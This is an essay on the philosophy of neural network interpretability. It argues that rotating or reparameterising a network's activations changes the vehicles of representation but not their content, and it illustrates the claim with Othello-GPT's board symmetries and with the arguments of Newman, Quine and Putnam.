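# From Coordinate Freedom to Indeterminate Content: Where Arguments in Neural Network Interpretability Go Wrong

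## Coordinates, vehicles and contents

A neural network computes its output in a series of steps, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the intermediate numbers to explain how a trained network works. Its findings are often claims about representation, such as that a certain pattern of numbers inside a language model represents that a noun is plural, or that a pattern inside an image classifier represents fur.

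A short argument threatens all such claims. Its premise is that anyone with access to a network can rotate the patterns inside it and adjust the rest of the network so that its behaviour stays exactly the same. This is true of many networks at least, and the proof takes one line. The argument concludes that nothing settles which feature is which, so the network has no determinate concepts. The premise alone doesn't establish this. The argument as given here is a reconstruction, since several recent papers assert the premise but draw a much more modest conclusion.

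### The compensation rule

Each layer of a neural network represents the input, such as an image or a sentence, as a list of numbers h, called the layer's activations. A list of two numbers specifies a point in a plane, or equally an arrow from the origin to that point. A list of four thousand numbers specifies a point in a space of four thousand dimensions, and the algebra is the same. Each number in h is a coordinate, and in many designs each coordinate is the output of one artificial neuron. A direction is an arrow in the same space, and measuring how far h extends along a direction means taking a weighted sum of h's coordinates. The next layer computes many such sums, each with its own list of weights, by multiplying each coordinate of h by the corresponding weight and adding the products. Any later part of the network that uses h, in this way or another, is a reader of h.

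The network's output is g(h), where g is everything the network does after h. An invertible transformation Q of the space is one that a second transformation, Q⁻¹, undoes. For any such Q, we can replace each state h with Qh, and replace g with a function that applies Q⁻¹ and then g. The output stays the same for every input, because g(Q⁻¹(Qh)) = g(h). This is the compensation rule. When a weight matrix W reads h, the rule replaces W with WQ⁻¹. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) proves the rule in this form.

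Suppose a layer has only two coordinates, the state is h = (3, 1), and the reader is w = (1, 2). The reader's output is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5. Let Q rotate the plane by 90 degrees, sending (x, y) to (−y, x). Q changes the state to (−1, 3) and the reader to (−2, 1). The output is (−1)×(−2) + 3×1, which is still 5.

The reader has to turn along with the state. The example happens to hide this, because the old reader (1, 2) also gives 5 on the turned state (−1, 3). Two more states bring it out:

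| State | Output of reader (1, 2) | Turned state | Output of turned reader (−2, 1) | Output if the reader stays (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5 | (−1, 3) | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 6 | (−3, 0) | 6 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |

If the network writes a plural verb when the output exceeds 4 and a singular verb otherwise, every sentence keeps its verb with the turned reader. Rotating without this compensation damages the network, because the old reader gives the sentence represented by (0, 3) a singular verb instead of a plural one.

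The rule holds in practice to within rounding error. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) describes a check on ten training runs of a small network with a hidden layer of 32 numbers. Rotating the layer and adjusting the output weights to compensate changed the outputs by less than 6×10⁻¹⁵.

As stated, though, the rule lets g become any function, so the result may no longer be a network of the same design. Most networks apply a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and rotating before such a function differs from rotating after it. In *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) catalogue the changes that a network can absorb into its weights alone. Two linear layers in a row can absorb any invertible Q. If the layers are separated by ReLU, a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the standard changes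 that remain are reordering the neurons and rescaling each one by a positive factor. With the function tanh, a neuron can change sign. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have exact symmetries of their own. Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. In theory, none of this vector's coordinates has special significance, but some do in practice, according to *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, a report from the AI company Anthropic.

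### What the rule's users conclude

Cain criticises the common practice of treating two states as similar in meaning when the angle between them is small. Rotations preserve angles, but the compensation rule also covers stretches, which do not. Cain trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, stretched its hidden layer, and compensated for the stretch. Every prediction stayed the same, but the angles changed. When Cain compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, on average only 72 per cent of the images on either list appeared on both. In a second network, which classified photographs, a stretch twenty times stronger along one axis than along another changed the nearest neighbour of more than a third of the images. Cain concludes that researchers should either use measures that such changes do not affect or state which coordinates they have chosen. Cain also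 holds that the two versions of a layer encode identical information, which conflicts with the sceptical argument about content.

Armenta (2026) argues in stronger terms in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* that hidden activations are "invariants of the network plus a choice of parameterization", and that applications that treat distances between them as basic are mistaken. Armenta proposes using a matrix computed from the network's local input–output function instead, which does not depend on the parameterization. The paper also reports that ordinary activations beat this matrix in five of six methods for detecting manipulated images, so they were still useful despite depending on coordinates. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) raises the larger worry that, if the same function could generally be computed with different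 geometries, geometry might be no basis for studying computation at all. It then gives conditions under which choosing the smallest weights restores a unique geometry.

These conclusions are about shapes and distances inside the network. They are different from the claim that nothing settles what a state represents, and the word "feature" is one reason that claim seems to follow from them more easily than it does.

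### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that "feature" sometimes means a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples of both uses from an influential 2020 paper on image classifiers by Chris Olah and colleagues. That paper says features "are connected by weights", which is true of neurons, but it also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

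Usage has not settled since. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses "feature" for a pattern in the input data and "feature vector" for the direction that encodes it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

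Philosophers remove this ambiguity by distinguishing vehicle from content. The vehicle is the internal state, direction or region that does the representing. The content is what the vehicle represents, for example that a noun is plural. It helps to also name the target, which is the part of the world, with its objects and relations, that a whole set of vehicles represents. On a road map, the vehicles are lines of ink and the target is the road network. Turning the map upside down changes the direction of every line, but the map still represents the same roads.

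"The features can be rotated" is therefore true of vehicles, but not of contents such as plurality. Researchers even use rotation to find contents. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, where the objects in each pair are either the same or different. Psychologists had proposed a simple algorithm for this task that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. No grouping of the network's neurons matched the algorithm's steps, but rotating a hidden layer revealed a match.

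### When a state represents something

Whether content survives a change of coordinates depends on what it takes to have content in the first place. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for a layer's states to represent a property of the input:

1. The states carry information about the property.
2. The network uses that information to perform its task.
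3. The states can get the property wrong, at least in principle.

Harding offers these as building blocks that many philosophical theories share, and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Each has a test. For the first, a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. For the second, the researcher removes only the information from a state and checks whether performance gets worse. Harding illustrates the third with an imagined case in which the language model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the researcher alters the state so that probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT's classification of the sentence then improves, the original state misrepresented the word.

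The condition about error is the disputed one. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) supports it by separating information, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. On this usage, a rock carries information about its own history without representing it. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, explain the problem with relying on correlation alone. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state, and that a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. The correlations fit the content "dog", with occasional mistakes, but they fit "dog or badly lit horse" equally well, with no mistakes. To decide between such contents, Landau and Keren look to the state's function and to the later subsystems that use it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the condition, arguing that the criteria for diagnosing a representation need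 not include error. It also objects to tying representation to one task at a time.

Geiger and colleagues identify a difficulty that does not arise from the choice of coordinates. If a network follows a simple algorithm on every input but one, an observer may describe the exception as a misrepresentation, or may describe the network as faithfully following a slightly odder algorithm. The exception counts as an error only if the observer prefers the simpler, less accurate description. This difficulty could support an argument that content is unsettled.

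A coordinate change gives a reader who accepts Harding's three conditions, with or without the third, no reason to think that the content has changed. Harding remarks that "individual messages are only informative relative to a decoding scheme", and the compensation rule changes the message and the scheme together. If a probe recovers grammatical number from h, the same probe preceded by Q⁻¹ recovers it equally well from Qh. If deleting that information from h spoils the verb, the matching deletion from Qh spoils it in the same way. A state that wrongly led to a singular verb still does after the change. All three conditions therefore hold after the change if they held before it.

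### Two kinds of change

A little notation makes this exact. Let c be the function that assigns to each vehicle its content, so that c(h) might be "the noun is plural". A coordinate change moves the vehicles and carries the assignment along with them. The new assignment, c′, satisfies

c′(Qh) = c(h).

Someone who applies the old assignment to the new vehicle, and is puzzled that c(Qh) differs from c(h), has repeated the mistake in the last column of the table, which is to rotate the state without changing its interpretation to match.

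Something quite different happens when the vehicles all stay where they are and the assignment itself changes. Take a target of three houses in a row, Ash, Birch and Cedar, in which the only relation is standing next to one another. Swapping Ash and Cedar preserves that relation: Birch still has both as neighbours, and the two end houses are still not neighbours. A one-to-one matching of a structure with itself that preserves all its relations, as this one does, is an automorphism. Call it a. If c assigns the houses to three vehicles, then a∘c (apply c, then a) assigns them in another way, with Ash and Cedar exchanged, and fits the pattern of neighbours equally well. The target-side change is

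c becomes a∘c, with every h as before.

Here we can at least ask which house a vehicle represents, as we can when two separate targets are isomorphic (alike in all the relations that matter). Other facts may determine the answer. Perhaps only photographs of Ash produce the first vehicle. Or perhaps the street runs downhill from Ash to Cedar and the slope is part of the target, in which case the swap is not an automorphism.

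Being free to choose the rotation Q does not make us free to choose the automorphism a. A plane has infinitely many rotations, but the row of houses has only one automorphism besides the identity, and the sloping row has none. Rotating the vehicles for the sloping row changes all their coordinates without making it unclear which house is which.

The sceptic's best reply relies on a rule from physics, that quantities which depend on a choice of coordinates do not count as facts about the system. The number 20 is not a fact about a room at 20 degrees Celsius, since a Fahrenheit thermometer gives 68. By the same rule, (3, 1) is not a fact about the network. This seems right, but it does not help the sceptic, because the function from inputs to contents does not depend on the coordinates. If h(x) is the state that input x produces, then c′(Qh(x)) = c(h(x)) for every x, so the function is the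 same after the change of coordinates and counts as a fact about the network under the same rule.

That reply assumes that c depends on what causes a state and on what the readers do with it. Some philosophers, as Williams and colleagues note, hold instead that content depends on a structural correspondence between the vehicles and the world. If that structure includes angles and distances, a stretch like Cain's could change what the states represent without changing behaviour. This is the most serious objection to treating every coordinate change as harmless. If it succeeds, two networks could behave alike but represent different things, and anyone could tell which was which by measuring their angles.

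### Underdetermined and indeterminate

A question is underdetermined by a body of evidence when that evidence does not settle it, and indeterminate when no fact of any kind settles it. The stretched network would be a case of underdetermination by behaviour, because the activations settle the question even though behaviour does not. *Symmetries of Neural Networks* describes a network's weights as "un-identified", since swapping two units in the middle layer does not change the mapping from inputs to outputs. It compares this with the rotation problem for factor models in statistics, where the same data fit many choices of axes. But a network stored on a computer has specific weights, so opening the file shows which unit comes first, even though input–output data cannot.

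The argument from rotation to indeterminate concepts has a general form, in which T is some change and E is the evidence that T does not affect, usually the network's behaviour.

1. T leaves E as it was.
2. T changes the vehicles, or changes which vehicles an analyst picks out.
3. ______________________
4. Therefore, no fact settles what the vehicles represent.

The first two lines concern evidence and vehicles, and the last concerns facts and contents. Whatever fills the blank must show that changing the vehicles produces rival assignments of content, and that if E does not decide between them, no other fact does. Cain and Armenta neither fill the blank nor assert line 4. For the simple rotation, the blank could be filled by the premise that a vehicle has its content in virtue of its coordinates alone, whatever the readers do, and that nothing makes one set of coordinates the right one.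 The table gives a counterexample to the first half of this premise, since (3, 1) and (−1, 3) differ in both coordinates but each produces the plural verb with its own reader.

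## Real underdetermination: the squares of an Othello board

In the example of the three houses in a row, a vehicle could stay the same while its content changed. The board game Othello provides a real case of this, in a kind of network researchers have studied closely.

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Letters name the columns and numbers name the rows, so d3 is the fourth square of the third row. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its colour, and the player then flips the trapped discs. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. Its vocabulary has 60 words, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The network begins with a random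 vector for each word, and nothing in its input indicates that c4 is next to d4. After the network had trained on 20 million randomly generated games, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

### Four ways to read the board

At the start of a game there are white discs on d4 and e5 and black discs on d5 and e4, and Black moves first. A square board has eight symmetries, including the identity, which leaves everything in place. Four of them swap the colours of the starting discs. A quarter turn, for example, takes the white disc on d4 to a square where a black disc starts. The other four preserve the colours: the identity, the half turn, and the reflections in the two diagonals. If x is the column and y the row, both numbered from 1 to 8, the half turn sends (x, y) to (9−x, 9−y). Reflection in the diagonal from a1 to h8 sends it to (y, x), and reflection in the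 diagonal from a8 to h1 sends it to (9−y, 9−x).

| Square | Role | Half turn | Reflection in a1–h8 | Reflection in a8–h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d4 | white disc | e5 | d4 | e5 |
| e5 | white disc | d4 | e5 | d4 |
| d5 | black disc | e4 | e4 | d5 |
| e4 | black disc | d5 | d5 | e4 |
| d3 | opening move | e6 | c4 | f5 |
| c4 | opening move | f5 | d3 | e6 |
| e6 | opening move | d3 | f5 | c4 |
| f5 | opening move | c4 | e6 | d3 |

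Black has four legal opening moves. d3 and c4 trap the white disc on d4, and e6 and f5 trap the one on e5. Every symmetry in the table maps these four moves to one another, and no two symmetries send d3 to the same square. Anyone who knew which physical square "d3" named could therefore work out all the other names. They could work out less from knowing some other squares. For example, the corner a1 can change places only with h8, never with h1, because a1 is on the diagonal with the two white discs and h1 is on the diagonal with the two black ones.

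### What random games leave open

Take a game that begins d3, c3 and apply the half turn to every move, which gives e6, f6. The second game is legal because the first one is. After each move the two boards are half-turned copies of each other, so they offer the same number of legal moves. A program that picks each move at random from the legal ones is then exactly as likely to produce one game as the other. If s is any of the four symmetries,

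P(s(game)) = P(game).

If someone renames every square by the half turn before the games are written down, any given set of records is as probable as it would have been under the old names. This holds for a set of any size, so a larger training set doesn't help show which names were used. One opening may turn up slightly more often than another by chance, but that is equally probable under all four naming schemes.

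*From States to Dynamics* (2026) describes the training games as sequences of legal moves chosen uniformly at random, whereas Li and colleagues describe sampling uniformly from the endpoints of the game tree. The two procedures give a particular game different probabilities, but each gives a game and its mirror images the same probability.

The recorded games still determine much of the board's layout. Swapping only the names a1 and b1, for example, would make some of them illegal. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a version with scrambled move names. The directions that encoded the board in the two versions were no more similar than random ones, with an average cosine of about 0.03 (identical directions would score 1). After a single rotation per layer, the similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned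 in the same way. The network had learned one layout under two sets of names. But the researchers specified which squares to pair when they aligned the directions, so the result doesn't show whether pairing the squares after a half turn of the board would fit equally well.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) make the stronger claim that a language model trained on Othello can identify the right positions on a board without any non-textual training. As evidence, they trained seven such models and aligned the internal states of different models without supplying matched pairs, reaching similarities between 73 and 97 per cent. For random games, the claim can be true only up to the four symmetries. Agreement between two models trained on the same square names is not evidence of which physical squares those names refer to.

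Human games might show which of the four naming schemes is right. Li and colleagues also used about 140,000 championship games. If most players put their first disc on the same physical square, although the four openings are equivalent, one move name will be more common than the other three, and only one naming scheme will fit both the records and the players' habit. This works only if the uneven frequencies come from the players. If players open anywhere they like and an archivist later turns every record so that it begins with f5, the frequencies reflect the archivist's convention and don't help identify the squares.

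One of the experiments in *Emergent World Representations* breaks the board's symmetry, though it was designed to test whether Othello-GPT had memorised its training games. The researchers removed every game with one particular opening, a quarter of the game tree, and trained a new network on 20 million of the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. Every symmetry except the identity maps the missing opening to one that is still present, so the remaining games have no symmetry. Someone who knew which physical opening was missing could therefore identify every square. The names of the squares are a matter of convention, and the paper's names for the openings, C5 for the missing one and D6, E3 and F4 for the others, are the usual ones after a left–right reflection.

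### Newman's objection

Othello leaves only four possibilities because we hold the rules of the game fixed. If we held nothing fixed, we would face a nearly century-old objection that threatens every theory on which structure determines content.

According to structural theories, vehicles represent a target at least partly because relations among the vehicles mirror relations in the target. Bertrand Russell defended a similar view about knowledge in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), arguing that we can know the structure of the external world but not the relations that have this structure. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928, and Votsis presents his reply as a theorem with a short proof in *Is Structure Not Enough?* (2003). Three objects are enough to illustrate the proof.

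Let p, q and r be three vehicles, with p leading to q and q leading to r. Mathematically, this relation is the set of ordered pairs {(p, q), (q, r)}. We can match the vehicles with any three objects, such as p with a teaspoon, q with the Moon and r with Lisbon, and define a relation T as the set {(teaspoon, Moon), (Moon, Lisbon)}. The matching preserves the structure because we built T by copying the pairs across. There are five other ways to match the vehicles with these objects, and each has its own relation that works equally well. So when we say that some relation gives these objects the structure of the vehicles, we are saying only that there are three of them. The general proof uses the same copying method for any collection with enough members.

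Newman anticipated the reply that T is a fictitious relation and that Russell had meant real ones. But someone who knows only a relation's structure can't tell whether it is real or fictitious. Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. Hilary Putnam later used permutations of objects to raise a similar problem about what words refer to.

Votsis defends the structural view of knowledge by arguing that a result can be provable in advance and still be informative when someone discovers it empirically. Arithmetic gives the sum of 133 and 123, but we still learn something about two piles of objects by counting them. This seems a fair answer to the charge that structural knowledge is trivial. It helps a theory of content much less, because an empirically discovered chain of three could still be a chain of almost anything. Votsis accepts this and calls it a myth that we can uniquely pick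 out physical relations or the things they relate.

### How much freedom, and what removes it

Newman's theorem permits far more than the symmetries of Othello do, and a reply that works against one may fail against the other. Three cases need separate treatment:

- A target may have automorphisms. The squares of the Othello board have four, so there are four ways to assign them to the same vehicles. Many targets have only the identity.
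- Two different targets may be isomorphic. Imagine a twin of Othello in which White moves first and the four starting discs have the opposite colours. Its game records are word for word the same as those of ordinary Othello, but a disc that is black in one game is white in the other.
- If we allow any relation whatever, as in Newman's argument, every collection of the right size will do.

The most common reply is to restrict the relations. Isaac (2019), in *The Allegory of Isomorphism*, points out that a claim of isomorphism makes sense only if both sides already have some structure. For example, anyone who asks whether the fractions and the whole numbers are alike in order means their usual orders. These differ because, unlike whole numbers, any two fractions have another between them, although it would be easy to invent an ordering of the fractions that matches the whole numbers. Li, Karamolegkou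 and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, answer Newman similarly. They compare two specific relations, nearness between word vectors in a language model and nearness between patterns in brain scans, and experiments can test whether these match.

I think this rules out the teaspoon, provided we can say which relations count and why. It doesn't rule out the half turn, which by definition preserves every relation in the rules of Othello, and it doesn't clearly rule out the twin game either. We could insist that the relevant property is being black rather than belonging to the player who moves first, but that assumes the content we were trying to establish.

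Causal links to the board can help determine which squares a network represents. Two Othello clubs could each train a network on records of games their members played at random. The clubs' clerks sit on opposite sides of the board, so one writes "e6" where the other would write "d3". The two sets of records have the same statistics and could, by luck, be identical. The same training procedure could then produce two networks with the same weights. But the clerks write "d3" for discs on different physical squares. If content depends on such causes, the networks represent different squares, and examining the weights would not reveal this. Outputs can supply a similar link. If a robot arm placed a disc for each predicted move, its wiring would connect each name to a physical square. In the terms of the previous section, the network underdetermines the content, but the content need not be indeterminate.

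Othello-GPT's random games are a harder case because nobody played them on a physical board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts the link from a move name to a square among the conventions that connect the network to the game. A defender of causal theories could say that the network inherits this convention from its trainers, but the trainers could adopt the half-turned convention tomorrow without changing the network or its past.

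Probes don't settle the matter either. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) use Othello-GPT to argue that language models meet informational and causal conditions on representation, since probes can read the board from the model's activations and editing those activations changes its moves. But researchers trained the probes on labels based on their reading of the move names. If they had rotated the labels by a half turn, the probe for d3 would have been the probe for e6, with the same accuracy.

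Causal theories must also specify which causes matter, so Landau and Keren appeal to a state's function. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, identifies a further difficulty for language models. People often use words for things that are absent, fictional or long past, so a word is an unreliable sign that its referent is nearby. Names in records of club games are much more reliable, because each one follows an actual move.

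### Exploiting a correspondence

The philosopher Nicholas Shea requires a system to exploit a structural correspondence before the correspondence can give its states content. Williams splits this requirement into two conditions: later processing must be sensitive to the relation among the states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the target. The colours of a person's neurons might mirror something in the world, but they fail the first condition because nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids, but they fail the second condition, as the teaspoon does, because the frog's success at catching flies has nothing to do with asteroids.

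For language models, the rival targets are the world and the statistics of text about the world. A model's states for colour words might mirror the similarities between colours, or they might mirror the ways people use colour words, which in turn mirror the colours. Which correspondence explains the model's success depends partly on what counts as success, and Williams uses the model's training history to settle that. If Poland quietly moved its capital to Kraków while most people went on writing "Warsaw", a model trained only to predict text would still succeed by answering "Warsaw". The same answer would be a failure for a model further trained on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, because that training selects for true answers.

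Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish the two targets. Researchers would adjust the geometry of a layer to bring it closer either to the real pairs of countries and capitals or to the pairs that most often occur together in text. These probably differ for Australia, which writers may mention with Sydney more often than with its capital. The adjustment that improved performance more would indicate which correspondence the model uses. Chen and colleagues found that pushing a model's states away from a city's correct map coordinates worsened the model's answers about the city's country. Williams objects that the study tested only one of the rival structures and scored answers by their truth, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that training on text alone does not rule out content about the world, and that whether any model has such content is still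 an empirical question.

The proposed experiment works only if the two structures differ somewhere, as Williams says in a footnote. An automorphism never provides such a difference. Any adjustment that brings Othello-GPT's states closer to the board under the usual names brings them equally close to the board under the half-turned names, so its effect on the model's success doesn't distinguish between the two namings.

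This would be true even if the network fully exploited the layout of the board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that describes the board state using one vector for each square and one for each colour. The vectors for the squares lay on a curved surface that followed the rows and columns of the board. When they used the probe to change the colour of a square inside the network, the predicted moves matched the altered board almost perfectly. These edits show that the network uses the state of each square, but they don't directly test whether it uses the distances between the vectors for different squares, as Shea's demand would require.

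### Decoding content from structure

In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) is more optimistic about structure. Lässig is interested in consciousness, and reasons that a brain state of seeing a red square could not equally be one of seeing a green triangle, so conscious states must have their content without an outside interpreter. The paper measures ambiguity as H(I|R), the uncertainty about the interpretation I that remains once we know the representation R.

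Lässig trained networks to classify handwritten digits, shuffled their ten output neurons, and tried to recover which neuron stood for which digit using only a table of similarities between the neurons' incoming weights. Lässig compared this table with an average from five networks with known labels, trying all 3,628,800 orderings of the neurons and keeping the best fit. This identified every digit correctly for networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. For ordinary networks it identified 38 per cent correctly, against 10 per cent for guessing, although both kinds of network classified digits about equally well.

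The experiment shows that a pattern of relations can be irregular enough to have only one good match. With only two output neurons, however, the pattern is symmetric, because swapping the neurons leaves the one similarity between them unchanged, so the method did no better than chance.

In a second experiment, Lässig used the same kind of evidence to estimate each input pixel's distance from the centre of the image, and accounted for up to 84 per cent of the variation. A pixel and its mirror image are equally far from the centre, so this experiment didn't test whether the relations distinguish left from right. Perhaps they do, since handwritten digits are lopsided.

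If we applied the matching method to networks trained on random games of Othello, the reference table of similarities between squares, averaged over enough networks, would have the same four symmetries as the game. Every ordering would then have three others that fit exactly as well, whichever network we tested. This leaves four equally good interpretations for d3, or two bits of ambiguity, and two for a1, or one bit.

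The labelled reference networks raise a separate doubt. Lässig argues that the method discovers structure instead of imposing it, unlike the conventions by which a computer reads a file as an image. That is true of the similarities, but the label "7" came from networks that someone had already interpreted. If another network sorted ten other things with the same pattern of similarities, the method would give them the names of digits. Lässig acknowledges that the measurements assume a context, including the dataset and the kind of network, and hopes that a decoder trained on many kinds of network could infer this context too. In tests, Lässig could tell from the weights whether a network had learned digits or items of clothing. This helps to distinguish targets whose structures differ, but not isomorphic ones.

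### Black and white, or mine and yours

Researchers have also disagreed about what Othello-GPT represents, in a dispute that evidence could resolve. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compare weighted sums of the activations, were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time at every layer. Probes with an extra nonlinear step were wrong as little as 1.7 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

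*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes for the new labels were up to 99.6 per cent accurate. For black and white, linear probes reached only 75 per cent and nonlinear probes 98.7 per cent, while always guessing the most likely colour gave about 62 per cent.

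At any single moment the two sets of labels are interchangeable, because "mine" means the color of the player about to move. But a black disc that nobody flips stays black while alternating between "mine" and "yours" with every turn. No single matching of the labels works for a whole game, so the rival contents are not isomorphic.

The difference also explains why nonlinear probes recovered colour more accurately than linear ones. To recover "black" from a network that encodes "mine" and whose turn it is, a probe must output "black" when the disc is mine and Black is to move, or when it is yours and White is to move. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the right answer in all four cases, but a nonlinear probe can combine them. The high accuracy of the nonlinear probes therefore showed that the activations carried information about colour, but not that the network used it.

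To test whether the network uses the direction for "mine" or "yours", Nanda and colleagues added it to the network's states and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors without the intervention and 0.10 with it. A single edit can't show whether the direction represents "mine" or a colour, since changing "yours" to "mine" on Black's turn also changes white to black. But the same direction works on both players' turns, even though it corresponds to opposite colours, which favours "mine". They also found attention heads, the components that carry information from one move to another, that alternated between looking at odd and even moves.

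Later work supports this reading. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", rising from 90.8 per cent in the first layer to 99.5 per cent, and observes that the rules for legal moves need only that distinction. Chawla and colleagues found that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also worked on variants of the game with different rules. A probe could do fairly well by tracking who placed each disc and ignoring all the flips, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses that simplified board as a baseline. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 per cent of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

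Nanda and colleagues are cautious about the general lesson. They imagine a neuron in a physics model whose activity is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who expects distance will call this a nonlinear code, but the law of gravitation uses the squared distance, so the square may be the more natural quantity. As with black and "mine", the answer depends on which quantity the later parts of the network use, and experiments can provide evidence about that.

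The same experiments do not rule out the twin game, because a network trained on its records would have the same directions for "mine" and "yours", the same alternating heads and the same response to every edit. The evidence shows that Othello-GPT keeps track of whose disc is whose, but nothing in the move lists indicates that the player who goes first has the black discs.

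## Quine and Davidson on reference and coordinate systems

In "Ontological Relativity", lectures he gave in 1968, W. V. Quine argued that no facts settle which objects a word refers to. If he is right, people's use of words leaves far more open than records of Othello games do. He compared asking what a word refers to with asking where something is without giving a coordinate system. Unlike Cain and Armenta, Quine asserted that something is indeterminate, so his argument is an example of what a sceptic about content would need.

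### Proxies and background languages

Quine imagines a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit goes by. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. The linguist could not settle this by pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the linguist must first decide which foreign phrase means "is the same as". If that phrase is translated as "belongs with", the speakers' answers fit "undetached part of a rabbit" equally well.

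Rabbits and their parts don't pair off one to one, so this translator has to adjust the grammar case by case. Quine's proxy functions avoid this problem by assigning each object a proxy that no other object shares. Nimtz (2005), in *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy*, describes how to use such a function to build a new interpretation of a language. Every name now refers to the proxy of its old referent, and every predicate applies to the proxies of the things it used to apply to. For example, an object's proxy could be its cosmic complement, the whole physical universe apart from that object. "Flopsy is a rabbit" would then mean that the universe minus Flopsy is the complement of a rabbit, which is true exactly when Flopsy is a rabbit.

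Quine concluded that it makes no sense to say in absolute terms what a word refers to. We can only translate the word into a background language, and the same question then arises for that language. Quine thought this was no more alarming than the relativity of position. A navigator gives a ship's position relative to certain axes, and someone can always ask where those axes are. In practice, we end the questions about position by pointing and the questions about reference by "acquiescing in our mother tongue".

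Donald Davidson agreed with Quine that reference is indeterminate but not, as Bennett (1985) explains, that ontology must be relative to a language. His reason, quoted in *A Defense of Derangement* (Pietroski, 1994), is that choosing a language fixes only "the way we answer questions about reference, not reference itself". The answer "'gavagai' refers to rabbits" uses the English word "rabbits", which has proxy interpretations of its own. By contrast, a navigator who gives a ship's distance from Greenwich states a real relation between two places.

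### Moving Mars

Hilary Putnam gave the argument its best-known form in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He permutes the objects, adjusts the predicates to match, and shows that every sentence keeps its truth value. We can check this with just three objects, Mars and its two moons, using a permutation that sends Mars to Phobos, Phobos to Deimos, and Deimos to Mars.

| Expression | Ordinary scheme | Permuted scheme |
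|---|---|---|
| "Mars" | Mars | Phobos |
| "Phobos" | Phobos | Deimos |
| "Deimos" | Deimos | Mars |
| "is a planet" | applies to Mars | applies to Phobos |
| "orbits" | relates Phobos to Mars, and Deimos to Mars | relates Deimos to Phobos, and Mars to Phobos |

The next table compares the ordinary scheme with the permuted one, and with a botched version in which only the names change their referents.

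| Sentence | Ordinary scheme | Only the names permuted | Names and predicates permuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars is a planet | true | false | true |
| Deimos is a planet | false | true | false |
| Phobos orbits Mars | true | false | true |
| Phobos orbits Deimos | false | true | false |

This small language has twelve simple sentences, three with "is a planet" and nine with "orbits", including odd ones such as "Mars orbits Mars". Permuting only the names changes the truth values of six of them. Permuting the predicates as well restores all the original truth values, because a thing belongs to a predicate's old extension (the set of things the predicate applies to) exactly when its proxy belongs to the new one. Sentences with "not", "and" or "every" depend on the same facts, so their truth values also stay the same. For example, "Everything that is not a planet orbits one" is true in both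 schemes.

Any of the other permutations would also work. The one that swaps the two moons and leaves Mars fixed requires no change to the predicates, because it is an automorphism, like the half turn of the Othello board. The rest work only because Putnam lets the predicates change, and Newman's objection relies on the same freedom.

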